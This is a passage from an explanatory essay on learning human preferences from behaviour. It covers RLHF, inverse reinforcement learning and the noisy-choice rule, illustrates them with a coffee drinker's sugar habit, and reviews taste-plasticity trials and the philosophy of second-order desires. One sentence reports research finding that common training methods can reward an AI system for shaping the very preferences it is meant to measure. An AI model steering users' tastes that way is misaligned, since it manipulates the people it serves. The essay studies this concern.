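# How far people can choose their preferences, and what this means for learning human values from behaviour

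## What it takes to learn a preference from behaviour

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee or a quiet street above a short commute. People are born with some preferences, pick up many more from upbringing and habit, and cultivate a few on purpose, as when someone goes to the opera every month hoping to learn to enjoy it. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long asked how far people can change their preferences and how much say they have in the change. Computer scientists now face these questions too, because they build systems that infer what people want from their choices, and the usual methods assume that people have settled preferences.

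A system shops for a coffee drinker and knows only that she adds sugar on 80% of mornings. Several explanations fit that record. The most obvious is that she prefers her coffee sweet, though not overwhelmingly. She might also always want sugar but find the bowl empty one morning in five. Or she might have taken sugar every day for months and then given it up for good, or be trying to give it up and failing four days out of five. Buying more sugar would please her if the bowl keeps running out, but it wouldn't help her if she is trying to stop.

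### Preference, liking, value and reward

Disciplines differ in what they mean by preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three readings: a disposition to choose one option over another, a subjective liking for it, and a judgement in its favour, all things considered. The coffee drinker could rank sugar first in her choices and last in her considered judgement. Both rankings are preferences, whether they appear in what she does, reports or feels.

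Liking is narrower. It is the pleasure she gets from an option while experiencing it, and it can differ from how often she chooses that option. She may add sugar out of habit, for example, and enjoy the cup no more than a plain one. A value is broader. It is a lasting standard, such as health or honesty, that she uses to judge many options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences derive from values and reasons. On a hard morning she may weigh comfort against health and then add the sugar, and an observer would see what she decided but not why.

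A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and engineers use it to represent what a person prefers. Economists use utility in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, a "value" is an estimate of future reward. Lambert (2025) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers use the word both for this estimate and for moral principles, and do not always make the difference clear.

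### Three ways from choices to preferences

The oldest method is revealed preference, the economists' doctrine that what a person chooses over the available alternatives shows what she prefers. Its mathematical support comes from representation theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency (for instance, that whoever ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C), then a utility function exists that reproduces them, and she can be described as maximising it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same idea in recommender systems, whose designers often presume that the item a user is most likely to click is the one she finds most rewarding. Taken strictly, revealed preference has trouble with the coffee drinker, because her choices on four mornings in five show that she prefers sugar, and her choice on the fifth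 shows that she doesn't.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to whole courses of action. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An observer in the kitchen would consider the drinker's other actions as well as the spoonful. If she crosses the room to fetch sugar from a high shelf, the trip is evidence that sweetness is worth the effort to her. Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives every outcome the same number and so fits anything she might do.

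In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system using a model of which outputs people rate higher. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and game-playing programs, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers while training the program to score well on it, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip. For language models, Lambert describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also uses worked examples and tasks with checkable answers. It remains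 the part that deals with style and with preferences too subtle to write down.

### The noisy-choice rule

All three methods need some account of the fifth morning. The standard one in machine learning lets people choose the better option most of the time and slip now and then. For two options, A and B, it reads:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the numbers the reward function gives A and B, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow those numbers. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the higher-scoring option approaches 1. Between these extremes, she often picks the lower-scoring option when the scores are close and rarely does when they are far apart. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) singles out this property as one the rule gets right. For example,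 the coffee drinker may skip the sugar one day in five, but she will hardly ever add salt by mistake.

Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. The two-option form is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the economists' binary logit model. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat comparisons and demonstrations as the same sort of evidence, a choice from a set of options, with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. For a comparison, the set is the two options shown, and for a demonstration, it is everything the person could have done. The paper also justifies the rule as the description that adds the least further assumption when we know only that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available.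 A wider margin means a lower β.

For the coffee drinker, A is sugar and B is no sugar. If x stands for β(uA − uB), the formula becomes 0.8 = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Then exp(−x) = 0.25, so x = ln 4, or about 1.39. This value of β(uA − uB) is all we can infer from her record using the rule.

The figure is the product of β and the gap in reward between sugar and no sugar, and the record cannot separate the two. The gap is 1.39 if β = 1, 0.69 if β = 2, and 2.77 if β = 0.5. A strong preference acted on carelessly and a weak one acted on carefully can produce the same 80%. Some of this ambiguity is harmless because it is only a matter of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to counting in dollars or cents, and prove that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves an optimal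 agent's behaviour unchanged. But it means we cannot tell from one person's 1.39 whether she cares about sugar more than her neighbour does. Chance adds further uncertainty, since an 80% rate over 100 mornings is comfortably compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 72% to 88%, which puts the figure between 0.94 and 1.99.

A reward function is useful because it can predict choices that nobody has observed. Suppose the same woman, offered honey or sugar, takes honey 80% of the time. Honey is then 1.39 above sugar, which is 1.39 above nothing. The rule therefore predicts that she will take honey over nothing 94% of the time (16 times in 17), a choice nobody has watched her make. Such predictions are only as good as the assumption about errors behind them.

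Even a small change to that assumption affects the estimate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however far apart the options are, because human raters make some mistakes that have nothing to do with difficulty. If the woman also chooses at random on 10% of mornings, those mornings account for 5 of the 80 percentage points for coffee. The other 75 must come from the 90% of mornings when she chooses deliberately, so the estimate rises from ln 4 to ln 5, or 1.61, even though nothing about her has changed.

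Most applications fix β at a single number for everyone and every question. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is especially damaging. This makes sense, because a system that assumes the drinker almost never errs will treat one absent-minded morning as strong evidence that she dislikes sugar. The same paper finds that a β estimated from data can account for many systematic biases as well as noise. But in a choice between two options, the rule always gives the better option at least an even chance, so it cannot describe a bias that leads most people to choose the worse one.

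Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the Linda problem as an example of such a bias. People read about a former student activist and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on their answers would learn to favour the mistake. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each answer is to reflect a bias, and they lower β for the suspect answers so that those count for less. They tested this on data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four, and the resulting model chose unbiased answers more often than one trained without the correction. But their test questions had a right answer,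 or at least a measured least-biased one, and a preference about sugar in coffee has neither.

### Where a preference comes from

If the record is not enough to determine how strong the preference is, it might help to know where the preference came from. Two distinctions are relevant here, and people often confuse them.

A preference is innate if it is present before any experience that could have taught it, and acquired if experience produces it. Either kind may be malleable, meaning that experience, effort or outside influence can change it. For example, newborn babies grimace at bitter tastes, yet many adults enjoy black coffee. These adults may still have the old aversion and make an exception for coffee, but their ranking of black coffee has reversed. Researchers have also tested whether the inborn liking for sweetness and the taste for salt can change.

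The other distinction is between chosen and unchosen preferences. A chosen preference is an acquired preference that the person set out to have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who practises an art form in order to appreciate it better. Most acquired preferences are not chosen. The coffee drinker may take sugar because her parents always put two spoonfuls in every cup, without ever having decided to like it that way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people's preferences adjust to the options available to them. Preferences formed this way are called adaptive preferences. For example, someone may stop wanting an education because she has no prospect of getting one, and it would be wrong to say she chose that preference, even though she acquired it.

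Neither distinction is visible in the 80%. Someone born with a sweet tooth, someone raised on sweet coffee and someone who trained herself to drink it sweet could leave identical records, but they might differ a good deal in how easily they would change and whether they would want to.

### Five conditions

The claim that a system can infer stable values from behaviour therefore packs several claims together. For it to hold, five conditions have to be met:

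1. The preference lasts.
2. The person's answer reports the preference and does not create it.
3. Choices suffice to recover it.
4. The system leaves it unchanged.
5. It is the preference that the system ought to serve.

Suppose the coffee drinker took sugar on the first 80 of 100 mornings and on none of the last 20. Fitted to the whole record, the rule still gives 80% and 1.39, which describe neither period, and its forecast for tomorrow is far too high. The error comes from the static-preference assumption, which is that one unchanging reward function describes a person throughout. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) traces the problem to the Bradley-Terry model itself, which treats real changes in preference as noise, as if the people answering had made mistakes. Lambert also contrasts the fixed rewards of reinforcement learning with human preferences, which keep drifting. The assumption is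 reasonable over a short enough period, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. It is adequate for predicting a week of someone's shopping, but probably not ten years of it.

An answer may accurately report a preference that doesn't last. Lambert notes that the way options are displayed influences what people prefer, and that a rater's preferences can shift while labelling many examples, although the training treats each answer as independent. Researchers disagree about whether preferences exist before someone asks about them. Horter and colleagues assume that people hold true preferences obscured by bias, so a good enough correction would uncover them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences from their reasons and values as they need them. If the drinker had no view about honey until somebody asked, a correction would have no earlier ranking to recover.

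Choices may also reveal too little about a preference, even when the preference is steady and every choice expresses it. The woman with the empty sugar bowl drank plain coffee because she had no sugar, and a system that doesn't know this will treat those mornings as evidence that she doesn't want it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk wherever the system has to guess which options a person had. Watching her in other kitchens would help. Amin and Singh prove that observing an agent in well-chosen environments can remove all the ambiguity except the choice of units, though only for an agent who never errs.

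The remaining conditions concern the system's influence on her preferences. A coffee machine that learns her habit and begins to add sugar by default may be strengthening the taste it is supposed to measure. Its influence is the difference between how her preferences develop with the machine and how they would have developed without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that common training methods can reward a system for exerting such influence.

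They also describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. Both requests are sincere. A system could infer both perfectly and still be unable to determine which to obey. The coffee drinker who is trying to give up sugar has the same conflict at once, since she wants the sugar and also wants not to want it. Wanting not to want it is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and it can't be inferred from her 80%.

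## Testing whether a taste is fixed: sweetness and salt

The first of the five conditions is that a preference lasts. Tastes are well suited to testing this because researchers can measure sugar and salt by weight, change how much of them people eat for months at a time, and compare adults with babies a few days old. They have done all of this, and the tastes for sweetness and salt seem to behave differently.

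### Three tests

The first test is whether the preference is present before learning. If a baby likes sugar the first time she tastes it, she cannot have learned to like it from experience. The second is whether the preference changes with exposure. Researchers give people much more or much less of a taste for several months and compare them with people who eat as usual. The third is whether the preference returns when exposure goes back to normal. If a liking for salt falls on a low-salt diet and rises again afterwards, it depends on the current diet; if it stays low, the change is more lasting. An innate preference may still change with exposure, so the result at birth does not determine the results of the other two tests.

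Each test has complications. Babies experience flavours before birth, because a foetus swallows amniotic fluid that carries flavours from the mother's diet. *First Bites*, a review of infant feeding, describes a trial in which pregnant women took capsules of garlic or a placebo before doctors sampled their amniotic fluid. The garlic was easy to smell in the samples from the women who had taken it. A preference that appears after birth need not come from experience, since some responses mature late, as teeth do. When researchers test the effect of changing exposure, the result depends heavily on what they measure, because how much sugar people eat, how sweet a drink tastes to them and how much they like it can each change without the others.

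### Sweetness from birth to adulthood

Newborns like sweetness. Liem and Russell (2019) report in *The Influence of Taste Liking* that babies relax their faces when they taste sugar water, suck more, and drink more of it than of plain water. According to *First Bites*, researchers at the Pennsylvania Hospital let newborns drink either water or a sucrose solution for five minutes, and the babies drank nearly three times as much of the sucrose solution. Bitter solutions make newborns gape and wrinkle their foreheads, yet they drink about as much of them as they do of water. Liem and Russell suggest that babies may dislike plain water too, which would make it a poor baseline. A researcher who measured only how much babies swallowed would have missed their aversion to bitterness.

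People like sweetness from birth, but how much they prefer changes with age. *Relationship between Sucrose Taste Detection Thresholds and Preferences* compares children, adolescents and adults, and the adults preferred weaker sugar solutions than either younger group. Differences in taste sensitivity cannot fully explain this, because the children needed a stronger solution than the adolescents to detect sugar, yet the two groups did not differ in the sweetness they liked best. Liem and Russell link the strong preference in childhood to growth, because sweetness in nature signals energy and children need a lot of it.

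Preference for sweetness may rise again in old age, according to *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, but only one of the nine studies of age it reviews included elderly people, who liked their iced tea sweeter than young adults did. Differences between age groups could also arise because older and younger people grew up with different food. Still, an estimate of how sweet a child likes her food at ten will probably be too high for her at twenty-five, even if nobody changes her diet.

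### The Sweet Tooth trial

The World Health Organization and several national agencies advise people to eat fewer sweet-tasting foods, including those sweetened without sugar, on the grounds that eating sweet foods often makes people like sweetness more. Čad, Mars and colleagues tested this idea on 180 healthy adults in the Netherlands in *The Sweet Tooth Trial*.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three diets for six months and supplied about half of what each person ate and drank. Sweet-tasting items made up 7% of the supplied foods in the low group, 35% in the regular group and 80% in the high group. The sweetness came from sugar, low-calorie sweeteners, fruit and dairy, and they designed the diets to be alike in energy, fat, protein and carbohydrate. They told participants that the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 17 people guessed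 its real purpose.

| Diet | Sweet share of supplied foods | Planned share of energy from sweet foods | Reported share, months 1 to 6 | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 10–15% | 14.3% | down 6.1 points |
| Regular | 35% | 25–30% | 20.7% | almost none |
| High | 80% | 40–45% | 27.0% | up 3.9 points |

To measure liking, Čad and colleagues prepared six foods at five levels of sweetness each. Three were familiar (strawberry lemonade, chocolate custard and plain cake), and three had flavours participants would not know well, such as tamarind cake. The researchers included the unfamiliar foods to detect any change in liking for sweetness in general, beyond the foods people ate every day. Participants tasted all five versions of a food side by side and rated each from 0 to 100. They did this before the diets, three times during them, and one and four months afterwards. At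 every visit they also ate breakfast from a buffet of sweet and savoury foods, and the researchers measured what they took.

The diets made no detectable difference to liking at any level of sweetness, in either familiar or unfamiliar foods. The groups also did not come to differ in how sweet the foods tasted to them, and they took similar shares of their energy from sweet foods at the buffet. That share fell from about 37% to 31% during the trial, but it fell in all three groups, so a researcher who had followed only the low group might well have attributed the fall to the diet.

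Four months after the diets ended, the groups no longer differed in how much sweet food they ate. The low and high groups had both gone back to getting about 20% of their energy from it, although the foods from the trial were still on sale in local supermarkets. Their liking for sweetness had never changed. Čad and colleagues take the return as a sign that adults seek a particular level of sweetness. That is a reasonable reading, but habit alone would produce the same pattern if people went back to their usual shops and breakfasts.

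A more serious limit of the trial is that the diets differed much less than the researchers planned. They aimed for a gap of about 30 percentage points between the low and high groups and got less than 13. The high group got 27% of its energy from sweet foods, close to the 28% that an earlier national survey found in the ordinary Dutch diet, so the trial did not test how a very sweet diet affects people's liking for sweetness. The intake figures also come from participants' own reports of one day a month. Urine tests supported them, but only 28% of the urine collections were complete. The researchers chose the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting a shift like those in earlier studies, so they could have missed a smaller one.

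The trial's funding is another reason for caution. The Dutch government shared the cost with companies and trade bodies that included the American Beverage Association, Cargill, Unilever and the International Sweeteners Association. These partners could give only non-binding advice, while an independent committee of scientists had binding oversight. Nestle (2026), in *Industry-funded study of the week*, objects that the funders have an interest in people not worrying about sweet food, and that sugar provides calories without nutrients whatever it does to anyone's liking. Her second objection is to the dietary advice people might draw from the trial, not to its measurements. The researchers partly protected the results from bias by registering their analysis plan and analysing the data before learning which group was which. Replication by other researchers would still be reassuring.

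### Other trials of sugar, and the question of childhood

*Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* (Prinz, 2023) describes an earlier trial by Wise and colleagues, in which people replaced 40% of their energy from sugars with nutrients that are not sweet. After three months, a vanilla pudding and a raspberry drink tasted sweeter to them, but they preferred the same levels of sweetness as the control group. Čad and colleagues note that they too went back to their old intake when the diet ended. Prinz works for the German Sugar Association, so his review, like the Dutch trial, has a possible conflict of interest, but he does point out that good studies are few and their results vary.

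The main evidence on the other side is *Switching from Sugar- to Artificially-Sweetened Beverages*, a twelve-week trial with young adults who regularly drank sugary drinks. Those who changed to water lost more of their liking for strong sugar solutions than those who changed to diet drinks. Tasting less sweetness could explain this result, but not why people who stayed on sugary drinks also lost more of their liking for one of the two strong solutions than the diet drinkers did, since these two groups both still drank something sweet every day. The tests also used sugar dissolved in water, which is much like the drinks themselves, so the results may apply mainly to drinks rather than to sweetness in general.

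All of these participants were adults, who may be too old to change. Čad and colleagues mention a study that linked sugar rationing in the first thousand days of life with less diabetes decades later, and suggested a lower lifelong preference for sweetness as one reason. *Exposure to a slightly sweet lipid-based nutrient supplement during early life* (Okronipa, Arimond and colleagues, 2019) tested early exposure more directly. It followed up a randomised trial in Ghana in which some women took a slightly sweet food supplement daily during pregnancy and for six months after the birth, then fed it to their babies from 6 to 18 months of age. The comparison groups received no sweet supplement.

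When the children were four to six years old, the researchers gave 624 of them pairs of sugar solutions and asked them to point to the one they preferred. Each new pair matched the child's last choice against a neighbouring strength, until the child settled on one. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the order of each pair reversed. On average, children who had received the supplement preferred a 14.9% solution and the others preferred 14.2%. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 5 percentage points would matter, and the data ruled out one that large, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

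Many of the children found the task hard. Okronipa and colleagues classed 39% of them as unreliable because their second-round answers were so far from their first. Without these children the average preference was 17.0%, compared with 14.6% for everyone. The comparison between the groups gave the same result either way, but including children who might have been pointing at random would noticeably change an estimate of how sweet a drink to offer.

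The Ghanaian result applies only to a small dose, since the supplement gave each child 1.6 grams of added sugar a day. At 18 months, about half of the children in both groups had eaten something sugary the day before. Studies in the United States found a larger difference. At ages six to ten, children whose parents had routinely given them sugar water as babies preferred a 23% sugar solution, while those who had rarely or never had it preferred 16%. But the studies did not randomly assign families to give sugar water, and parents who give it to a baby may go on giving the child sweet drinks for years. It is therefore still unclear whether a heavy early dose has a lasting effect.

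Exposure does seem to teach children which foods should be sweet. Okronipa and colleagues cite an experiment in which children who tasted sweetened tofu repeatedly over several weeks came to prefer it to salted and plain tofu. Their general liking for sweetness may not have changed. So evidence for a stable sweet tooth isn't evidence that the coffee drinker will always want sugar in her coffee. She could get used to drinking it plain and still enjoy cake as much as ever.

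### Salt

Testing at birth is less conclusive for salt. Babies between one and four days old seem mostly indifferent to it, but at about four to six months they start to prefer salted water to plain. *Reducing Sodium in Foods* attributes this change to experience, whereas Liem and Russell think the preference is innate because it does not depend on earlier exposure to salt. *Infants' and Children's Salt Taste Perception and Liking* adds that, in animals, the mechanisms for tasting salt mature after birth, so newborns may not yet be able to taste it. By about three, children reject salted water as adults do but enjoy salt in foods that are usually salted in their culture, so at least this part of the preference must come from experience.

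When adults change how much salt they eat, the amount they like appears to change in the same direction. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), researchers tested young adults for two months, then put them on low-sodium diets, which they managed themselves for five months. The amount of salt the dieters found most pleasant in soup and crackers fell, but it did not fall in a control group who ate as much salt as they liked.

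*Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986) followed people for a year and let them salt a cream soup to their own taste. Those on a low-sodium diet first salted it to 0.72%, but by week 24 they salted it to only 0.33%. They also came to rate very salty soup lower and mildly salted soup higher. They added similar amounts of salt at weeks 13, 24 and 52, so most of the change happened within about three months and lasted to the end of the study.

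This is good evidence because, although a low-sodium diet restricts what people eat, the participants could add as much salt to the soup as they liked and still made it less salty. Their ratings agree with their choices, so it is unlikely that they were only resisting a wish for more salt.

In a third study, *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (1987), eleven students ate all their meals and snacks at a research centre. After three weeks, the researchers cut the sodium in the food from about 135 to 70 millimoles a day for the next ten weeks. A saltshaker was always available, and the students did not know that the researchers were weighing it. They could have made their food as salty as before, but they replaced less than a fifth of the missing salt, so their total intake fell by more than a third. Yet taste tests, including tests of preference,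 showed no change.

The 1987 result suggests caution in inferring preferences from intake. An observer who saw the students eat much less sodium for ten weeks might have wrongly concluded that they had lost some of their taste for it. The result also conflicts with the two earlier studies, where the preference did change. The conflict may come from the small number of students, or from a restriction that was too mild or too short. The saltshaker could also have mattered. Liem and Russell point out that salt on the surface of food, as on potato chips, tastes stronger than the same amount of sodium inside bread. A little salt from the shaker might therefore have kept the meals tasting nearly as salty as before. *Reducing Sodium in Foods* reports a view that would fit this, that preferences follow how salty food tastes rather than how much sodium people consume, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

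Another possible explanation is that the 1982 dieters knew what they were giving up, because they managed their own low-sodium diets. People who have worked at a diet for months may be inclined to report that they no longer miss the salt. The Dutch sweetness trial guarded against this by hiding its purpose. Resolve and habit could also have affected how much salt the 1986 participants added to their soup, though either seems unlikely to explain a fall of more than half.

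These studies tell us little about whether people regain their old liking when they return to their old diet. The students went back to the saltier food in their last week, but their preferences had not changed in the first place. *Confection Confusion*, a review of diet and taste, offers some evidence from the opposite direction, reporting that people who eat more salt come to like saltier food. *Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes* describes the shift on a low-sodium diet as permanent after 4 to 12 weeks, but if liking can rise with intake as well as fall with it, the shift probably lasts only as long as the diet.

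The evidence that diet changes liking is stronger for salt than for sweetness, and *Taste Plasticity in Nutrition and Health*, a 2025 review, reaches the same conclusion. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the low-sweetness group in the Dutch trial cut its sweet foods by about 30%, and a larger cut might have had an effect.

### New foods, coffee and chilli

Newborns have no ready response to the flavours of most foods people like, and experience has much more influence on whether people come to like these flavours. *Communicating hunger and satiation in the first 2 years of life* describes a study of babies who had drunk a formula made from broken-down milk protein, which tastes more bitter, sour and savoury than ordinary milk. At four to nine months, they ate more of the bitter, sour and savoury cereals than other babies did, and made fewer faces of disgust. Babies whose mothers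 had drunk carrot juice while pregnant or breastfeeding also showed more enjoyment of cereal with carrot juice.

Babies are born with an aversion to bitterness, so the bitter formula shows that experience can change an innate response. According to *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited*, the effect is greatest when babies start on the formula soon after birth, and it can last for years. Children who had drunk it preferred sour juices at the age of four or five. But babies raised on the formula did not eat more broccoli than others, even though broccoli is also bitter.

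Repetition does not always increase liking. In *The Effect of Sugar-Free Versus Sugar-Sweetened Beverages on Satiety, Liking and Wanting*, children had the same kind of drink for 18 months, either with sugar or without. Their liking for it fell by more than a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The drinks were pleasant to begin with, so the children had little dislike to overcome and long enough to grow bored of them.

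Coffee and chilli are usually unpleasant at first, because coffee is bitter and chilli sets off the nerve endings that detect painful heat. Adults who love them have learned to, and familiarity is probably only part of the reason. Liem and Russell explain that people also learn to like foods that repeatedly come with something good. Coffee often comes with company and a lift from the caffeine, and at first with milk and sugar. Chilli comes in meals that hungry people are already enjoying. People who love hot food still feel the burn, so they can learn to like it without losing the original response.

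Caffeine can also lead people to consume more of something without growing to like it more. *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population* compared people given a soft drink with caffeine to people given the same drink without it. Those who got caffeine drank more. They also liked the drink slightly more, scoring it 6.3 out of 9 against 6.0, but neither group's liking changed between the start and week six. This suggests that rising consumption of a caffeinated drink is a poor sign of growing enjoyment. Because people liked this sweet drink from the first sip, the trial doesn't show how anyone learns to enjoy black coffee, or whether people who decide to like coffee can do so by drinking it.

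### What an observer would infer

Suppose a system used the noisy-choice rule to estimate how much each group in the Sweet Tooth trial preferred sweet food, with only the food diaries as data. As a rough approximation, it could treat each calorie as a choice between sweet and other food. The low group chose sweet food 14.3% of the time, which gives an estimate of ln(0.143/0.857), or −1.79. The estimates for the regular and high groups are −1.34 and −0.99. These estimates would imply that the three groups had different tastes. When the diets ended and all three groups returned to about 20% sweet food, the new estimates would imply that two of the groups' tastes had changed. The trial's own measurements of liking contradict both inferences.

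As with the empty sugar bowl, the estimate was wrong because it ignored which foods people had available. The low group had mostly savoury food and the high group mostly sweet, so they ate differently despite liking sweetness equally. At the buffet breakfast, where everyone had the same options, the groups chose alike, and their behaviour was a good guide to their liking.

Sodium intake alone does not show whether someone's taste for salt has changed. The dieters in the 1982 and 1986 studies ate less sodium and came to prefer less salt, but the students in the 1987 study also ate less sodium and their preference stayed the same. To tell these groups apart, the researchers had to give people food at several levels of saltiness and find out which they liked, or let them salt it themselves.

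Much of the gap between eating and liking in the Dutch trial was created by the researchers, who supplied half of the food and had dietitians encourage people to follow the menus, to make the groups eat differently. We should therefore not conclude from the trial that intake is usually a misleading guide to liking. People who do all their own shopping probably eat closer to what they like. *Is Sweet Taste Perception Associated with Sweet Food Liking and Intake?*, for example, found that young women who enjoyed very sweet solutions also consumed more sugar in daily life. The trial's participants kept some freedom as well. They could eat as much or as little of the supplied food as they wanted and buy the rest themselves, which may be why the high group never came near its target.

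Still, many people eat food that someone else has chosen, whether a parent, a canteen or a partner who does the shopping. Like the Dutch researchers, the system that shops for the coffee drinker chooses food for someone else. If it buys sweet things, she will probably eat more of them, and the system could then wrongly attribute this to her taste rather than to its own purchases.

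## How people change their own preferences on purpose

In the diet trials, researchers decided what people would eat and then measured whether their tastes changed to match. The coffee drinker who is trying to give up sugar is running a similar trial on herself. She already knows she wants to prefer plain coffee to sweet, but she needs a way to develop that preference.

### Deciding to like something

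Suppose someone's friend offers her £1,000 if she prefers the taste of plain coffee by midnight. She doesn't have to drink any, and an infallible brain scan will check whether she prefers it. The money gives her a very good reason to want to like plain coffee, but it doesn't make the coffee taste any better. She can choose to order, finish and praise a plain coffee, and still not enjoy it.

Direct control means coming to prefer something by deciding to. This seems impossible for most likings, because we would decide based on the advantages of having the liking, but whether we like a coffee depends on how it tastes. Whether we can directly control a preference also depends on what we mean by the word. If the coffee drinker's preference is whatever she chooses, she can reverse it tomorrow by not adding sugar. If it is her considered judgement, a convincing argument that sugar harms her teeth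 could quickly reverse it, although the £1,000 could not. People who disagree about whether we choose our preferences may mean different things by "preference".

Indirect control means doing something she can do at will that later changes what she likes. She could cut the sugar by a quarter of a spoonful each week, or have her coffee with friends who drink it plain. She could also tell her colleagues that she has given up sugar, so going back would be embarrassing. These methods take time, and she has to keep them up while she still prefers sweet coffee.

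Success also depends on facts about the taste that determination can't change. Eating less salt for a few months fairly reliably leads people to prefer less salty food, but the same effort might not work for sweetness. The coffee drinker also needs some reason to want the new taste before she has it. Philosophers disagree about what that reason could be, and about whether she can know enough to choose well.

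### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" gives the best-known account of second-order desires, such as the coffee drinker's wish not to want sugar. Frankfurt contrasts these with first-order desires, such as the desire for the sugar itself. He is most interested in what he calls second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, but does not want to take it.

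He then compares two addicts who both want the drug and also want to abstain. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't mind which desire wins, as Pomona College's notes on the paper explain. If both keep taking the drug, an observer who knows only what they do will infer the same preference for each, and will miss that the unwilling addict would welcome help in stopping.

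Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* distinguishes freedom of action, which is being able to do what one wants, from freedom of the will, which is being free to want what one wants to want. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will. If a virus permanently spoiled the coffee drinker's taste for sugar, she would have the preference she had hoped for, but on Frankfurt's view she would not have exercised free will in getting it, because it came by luck. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that a desire may be someone's own because of its role in her life, rather than because she controls it. A liking for the sweet coffee her parents made might then be as much her own as one she had worked to acquire.

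Richard Jeffrey proposed a formal account of preferences about preferences in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974). He treated having a preference as one more thing that a person can rank. Suppose a coffee drinker prefers sweet coffee but would rather be someone who prefers plain. If S stands for sweet coffee, P for plain, and > for "preferred to", her first-order preference is S > P and her second-order preference is (P > S) > (S > P). These don't contradict each other, because the first ranks coffees and the second ranks preferences.

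It is hard to explain where a person's ranking of her own preferences comes from. Suppose someone who likes sugar in her drinks wishes she preferred them without it. If she judges each preference by what it would lead her to drink, and judges the drinks by her present tastes, the preference for sugar comes out best because it leads to sugar. On those assumptions, anyone minimally rational prefers the preferences she already has, and there could be no unwilling addicts, who want a drug but wish they didn't. The assumptions probably leave too much out. She may care about her health in ten years' time, which her liking for this morning's drink does not reflect. Or her wish may be a judgement that the other preference would be better to have, which need not follow from her current rankings.

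Neither Frankfurt nor Jeffrey explains how she might change her taste for sugar. Her second-order preference gives her a motive to use indirect control, but she can hold that preference for years without her taste changing.

### Acting on a value one doesn't yet have

Unlike the coffee drinker, people who set out to love classical music or philosophy often don't know what they are aiming for. In an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher Agnes Callard considers two common explanations of how someone comes to care about such things. One is that upbringing and events alone make them care, which leaves out the effort many people remember making. The other is that they decide to care. But Callard says that while she was becoming a philosopher she didn't really know what a philosopher was or why anyone would want to be one, and by the time she knew enough to decide, she already was one.

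In her book *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people learn to value things, starting from a partial grasp of what is good about them. She calls this aspiration and distinguishes it from ambition, in which a person knows from the start what she will get out of success. Someone who wants a million pounds and knows why is ambitious. If she takes up a career for the money and gradually discovers that the work has rewards she had not expected, her ambition may turn into aspiration.

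Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) names her Jane and adds a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get one without understanding music, but Jane wants to value music for its own sake and can't yet say what that would be like. She has to force herself through symphonies and promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer.

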